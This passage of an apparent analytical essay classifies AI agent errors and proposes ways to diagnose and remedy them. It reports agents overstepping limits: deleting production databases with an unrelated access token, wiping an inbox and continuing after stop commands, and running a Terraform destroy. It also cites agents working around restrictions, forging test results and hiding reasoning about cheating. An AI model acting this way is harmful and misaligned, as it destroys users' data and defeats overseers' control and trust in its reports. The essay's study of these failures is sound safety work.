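The first part is the success rate when each category gets its best remedy, and the second is the success rate when every category gets the one remedy that works best overall. If one remedy is best for every category, the gain is zero. The invented figures below show a case where the categories help.

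| Remedy | Forgotten instructions (60% of failures) | False beliefs (40%) | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction | 50% fixed | 10% fixed | 34% fixed |
| Supply the missing fact | 20% fixed | 40% fixed | 28% fixed |
| Best remedy for each | 50% fixed | 40% fixed | 46% fixed |

With perfect labels, matching the remedy to the failure fixes 46% of failures, 12 percentage points more than always repeating the instruction. The success rate falls to 40% if the labels are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 34%, which is no better than always repeating the instruction. A scheme with vague but reliable categories could therefore be more useful than one with precise causes that scorers often get wrong.

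### An experiment to compare the schemes

Researchers could compare the schemes by having two groups of scorers label the same failed runs, each group using one scheme, and seeing which labels lead to better repairs. Both groups should receive the same wrong step. Otherwise, one scheme might seem better only because its users were better at finding errors. For omissions, scorers could receive the last point at which the agent could still have done the missing step.

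The researchers would also need a common set of remedies. These pairings are illustrative, with the existing categories taken from Rahman and colleagues' codebook.

| Remedy | Clinical category | Existing category |
|---|---|---|
| List the required changes still missing | Omission | Premature "done" |
| List the actions that have succeeded | Perseveration | Lost progress track |
| Clear failed actions from the history | Perseveration | Repeated same action |
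| Hide look-alike objects | Object substitution | Wrong target |
| Supply a missing fact | None | False assumption |
| Ask for a new plan | None | Flawed strategy |

Perseveration appears twice because redoing finished work and retrying a failed action may need different remedies. The last two remedies have no natural clinical category, so the clinical scheme starts at a disadvantage on unfamiliar problems. Half of the tasks should be routine and half unfamiliar, with results reported separately for each kind.

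The researchers could then restore each run to the chosen point and try every remedy on every failure, whatever its label. From the results, they could calculate how often each scheme would have led them to a successful remedy. They should work out the best remedy for each category on one set of tasks and test those choices on another. Otherwise, a scheme with many categories could seem to do well just by fitting the quirks of particular runs.

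Luan and colleagues' replay method would suit this experiment, but it needs an environment that researchers can fully restore. In one of their replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had accepted in the original run. Simulated services would avoid this problem.

The comparison also needs two baselines. Continuing the run from the same point without any remedy would show how many failures disappear by chance. Giving every failure the best single remedy would show whether choosing remedies by category works any better.

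If only the clinical scheme led to a successful repair in 10% of failures, and only the existing list did in another 5%, the researchers would need about 470 independent failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Continuing each failure five times with each of six remedies and five times without a remedy would take about 16,500 continuations, fewer than the 25,930 attempts in Li's study of duplicate actions.

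If the clinical scheme did better only on routine tasks, engineers could use it there and keep a list of reasoning errors for everything else. If neither scheme beat the best single remedy, engineers would gain more from locating errors than from classifying them.

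## Which sequencing errors lead to harm?

The type of sequencing error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Leaving a cup of coffee unstirred and changing a database without backing it up are both omissions, but the first makes a slightly worse drink, while an agent that does the second may destroy years of work. The harm depends on what the step changes or protects, whether anyone can undo the error, and who is relying on the result.

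An incident in April 2026 shows how much the ability to undo an action matters. An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data at once. Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, so the same error made there might have been only a nuisance.

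### Unsafe actions in agents' runs

Rahman and colleagues audited all 2,518 of their runs for safety, including those that completed the task. A language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, or about 26 per 1,000 runs. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). None of the 65 was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases.

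A clinical scorer could count most of these actions as action additions, because the tasks didn't require them. The label is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish destroying a database from eating the cheese meant for a sandwich.

The step-by-step labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, because they covered only errors that led the agent away from completing the task. An agent can delete somebody's data and still complete its task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still passed. A simple search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so an auditor has to read the actions in context.

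The audit is less informative about how often agents cause serious damage in runs that complete the task. Between 3 and 14 of the about 1,150 completed runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. These were benchmark runs, and agents in real use may have wider access or better safeguards.

### An instruction lost from the record

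In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, then ran to the computer to stop it by hand. Willison (2026) reproduces her post about the incident. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

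According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the agent's record with a summary. The summary left out the instruction to wait. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never filled the agent's context. A safety test for agents therefore needs some runs long enough to trigger compaction.

If Yue is right, the agent omitted the required step of getting approval. A scorer could also call this an order error, because approval had to come before the deletions. The cause, which neither label covers, was that a constraint had dropped out of the record. The agent could not knowingly break a rule it no longer had, so the first deletions look like a lapse rather than a violation.

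The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. The software around the model may have held her messages back until the current commands had finished, which would be a fault in that software. If the model read them and carried on, its behaviour was closer to a violation. The screenshots don't show which happened. The first deletions may instead have come from a leftover instruction to "be proactive". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed every such instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

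### The right command on the wrong target

A few days later, a coding agent deleted the platform behind a series of online courses, as Grigorev (2026) describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file", which was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without this file, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began creating duplicates of existing resources.

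Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied an archive containing the missing state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It reasoned that Terraform should remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them, so it ran the "destroy" command. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

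This is an object substitution in form, because the agent ran a suitable command with the wrong state file. It also omitted a safeguard by not first listing what the command would delete. The error was a slip if the agent had correctly identified the duplicate resources but lost track of which state file was in place. If it thought the old file listed only duplicates, it was instead carrying out a plan based on a false belief.

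Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing state file alone could not have caused the loss, because Terraform destroys only what its state file lists. The platform was in danger only once the old file was back. People also made some of the important decisions. Claude had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Amazon found a hidden copy of the database and restored it after 24 hours. Without that copy, the same agent error would have caused a permanent loss.

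The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify. Crane, the company's founder, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to request the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

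When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, this was mainly a planning error, because the agent deleted the volume it meant to delete but was wrong about what the volume held. A clinical scorer would probably record an action addition, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

The agent also listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. But a model can write a plausible explanation from the record of its actions without access to what caused them. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Reasoning from before the deletion, in which the agent recognised a rule and disregarded it, would be much better evidence of a violation. The agent's use of a token from an unrelated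 file is also suspicious, although it may have assumed it could use any token on the computer.

The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

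### Repeated actions and unfinished work

Repetition does the most damage when each action has a new, irreversible effect, and some of this repetition isn't perseveration. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Each pass removed different emails, so the agent wasn't redoing a finished action, but the damage kept growing. Limiting how many emails an agent can delete before someone approves more would contain both this kind of loop and true perseveration.

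When an agent declares a task finished too early, the harm often comes later, when somebody relies on the report. An unfinished backup does no harm until the original fails. Grigorev and Crane both discovered that their backups were less independent than they had thought. Grigorev's disappeared with the database, and PocketOS's were on the volume that the agent deleted. An agent that made a similar copy and reported "backup complete" would give its user the same false confidence, even though it had carried out every step.

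Scoring should therefore depend on whether someone can restore the data, not on whether the agent ran a backup command. Grigorev now has an automated job that restores the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. A scorer could do the same before giving an agent credit for the backup.

### Weighting errors by severity

An opportunity-adjusted error rate treats every error of a kind as equally serious. To estimate harm, a scorer also needs to know how likely each error is to be repaired and what it costs either way:

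expected cost = p × [u × R + (1 − u) × L]

Here p is the chance that the error occurs in one run, u is the chance that someone repairs it, R is the cost of the repair, and L is the cost if nobody can repair it. The figures below are invented and apply to an office agent that bills clients and manages projects.

| Error | Chance per run | Chance of repair | Cost of repair | Cost if permanent | Expected cost per run |
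|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a note in the team log | 10% | 90% | $1 | $20 | $0.29 |
| Charging a client twice | 2% | 95% | $50 | $1,000 | $1.95 |
| Deleting the wrong project database | 0.1% | 50% | $5,000 | $200,000 | $102.50 |

The agent leaves out a note 100 times as often as it deletes a database, but deletions account for about 98% of the expected cost. Halving the missing notes would save less than 15 cents per run. An undo window that raised the chance of recovering the database from 50% to 99% would cut the expected cost of deletions to $6.95, even if the agent made just as many errors.

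Ordinary testing would probably miss the most harmful error. If a deletion occurs in 0.1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that fifty runs would contain none. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Someone who knows the work should therefore rate the severity of each step before testing starts, and testers should create situations that make the worst errors more likely, such as a full disk or an out-of-date state file.

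An assessment of harm also needs to include the effects on other people. PocketOS's customers had not chosen the agent, the token or the cloud provider, but they spent their Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand.

### Incoherent and systematic failures

An agent that deletes the wrong database once in fifty runs needs a different response from one that does so every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this difference by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the models' errors into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance:

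incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

If a single yes-or-no outcome goes wrong with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to a total error of p, and the incoherence is 1 − p. A deletion that happens in 2% of runs has an incoherence of 0.98, and one that happens every time has an incoherence of 0.

To calculate incoherence over several tasks, the researchers add up the variance and divide it by the total error. Suppose two agents each fail a fifth of their attempts at five tasks. One always fails the same task and never fails the others, so its incoherence is 0. The other fails each task a fifth of the time, so its incoherence is 0.8. Only the second is likely to succeed if it retries a task it failed.

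Hägele and colleagues studied models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all now old. The models' failures became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, including when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

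RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure doesn't match the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model that almost never fails can score as very incoherent because its few errors are scattered. He also pointed out that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. One of the researchers accepted some of this in a reply and suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency". In another reply from the team, Sohl-Dickstein said that their blog post now states clearly that the measure is separate from how often a model fails.

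*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the link with length. A short argument can make only a few of a question's answers look plausible, while a longer one can support more of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, not because the models lose track of the task. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions best, and it is less clear how it would account for the same pattern in software repair.

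Even if the finding holds, incoherent failures aren't the same as slips. If compaction always removed the instruction to wait, an agent might delete emails in every run, and that lapse would be consistent. An agent that cheats only when it thinks of a way to would commit violations with high variance. Developers can use the measure to help predict whether a failure will recur, but not to tell whether the agent broke a rule knowingly.

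If the first attempt does permanent damage, it also matters less that a second would probably succeed. Hägele and colleagues reduced variance by averaging many answers to the same question, but they note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because people usually can't reset the world between attempts.

### Choosing a remedy for a slip or a violation

Deliberate workarounds, like faked results, do not fit the clinical scheme, because calling a deliberately skipped check an omission makes it sound like forgetfulness. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that in most of the cases it found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

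*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to tell whether an agent lost important information, failed to look for it, or understood the situation and made a harmful choice anyway. Researchers would first repeat the failed decision with the information placed just before it. If the agent still failed, they would give it an explicit chance to ask for more information. They would attribute any failure that persisted after both changes to the third cause. From the available accounts, Yue's agent seems to have lost important information, while the PocketOS agent seems to have failed to look for it.

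Nobody appears to have run this test on these incidents. An improvement after a reminder wouldn't prove that the agent had forgotten the rule, because a reminder could also deter an agent that knew the rule and would otherwise have ignored it. Investigators still need the agent's reasoning from before the action.

For a slip, a developer should make the right step harder to miss. The software could keep Yue's rule outside the part of the record that compaction summarises, or hold every deletion until the user approves it. A clear label on each state file might have helped Grigorev's agent. Reminders are unlikely to prevent a violation, because the agent already has the rule. The developer needs to find out what encouraged the agent to break it, such as training that rewarded a passing test however the agent obtained it. They should also search other runs for the same behaviour, limit the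 agent's access in the meantime, and stop relying on its reports of success.

Developers who mistake a slip for a violation waste effort on the wrong part of the system. If a developer trained Yue's agent to respect instructions more strictly, the next compaction could still remove the instruction. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told a Cursor agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the feature that enforces such limits, though it looks like defiance. Punishing a model for its reasoning can also backfire. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

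Developers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a deliberate act as an oversight, which leaves the agent's motive unaddressed. If an agent forges a test result and the developer only reminds it to run the tests, it might forge the next result more convincingly. If the developer blocks the particular command that an agent used to get around a restriction, the agent may find another.

When the cause is unclear, controls outside the model are the safest first step because they don't depend on the diagnosis. Railway's undo window would let a customer reverse a deletion whether the agent made it deliberately or because of a false belief. A token that can only manage web addresses can't delete a database, whatever the agent intends. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious, while Crane says tokens had no such limits.

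Some controls stop only slips. After the deletion, Grigorev turned on a setting that blocks the removal of important resources, but noted that a command can switch it off. The setting is enough to stop an agent that has picked the wrong state file. To stop an agent that would switch the setting off to finish the job, only a person should have permission to change it.
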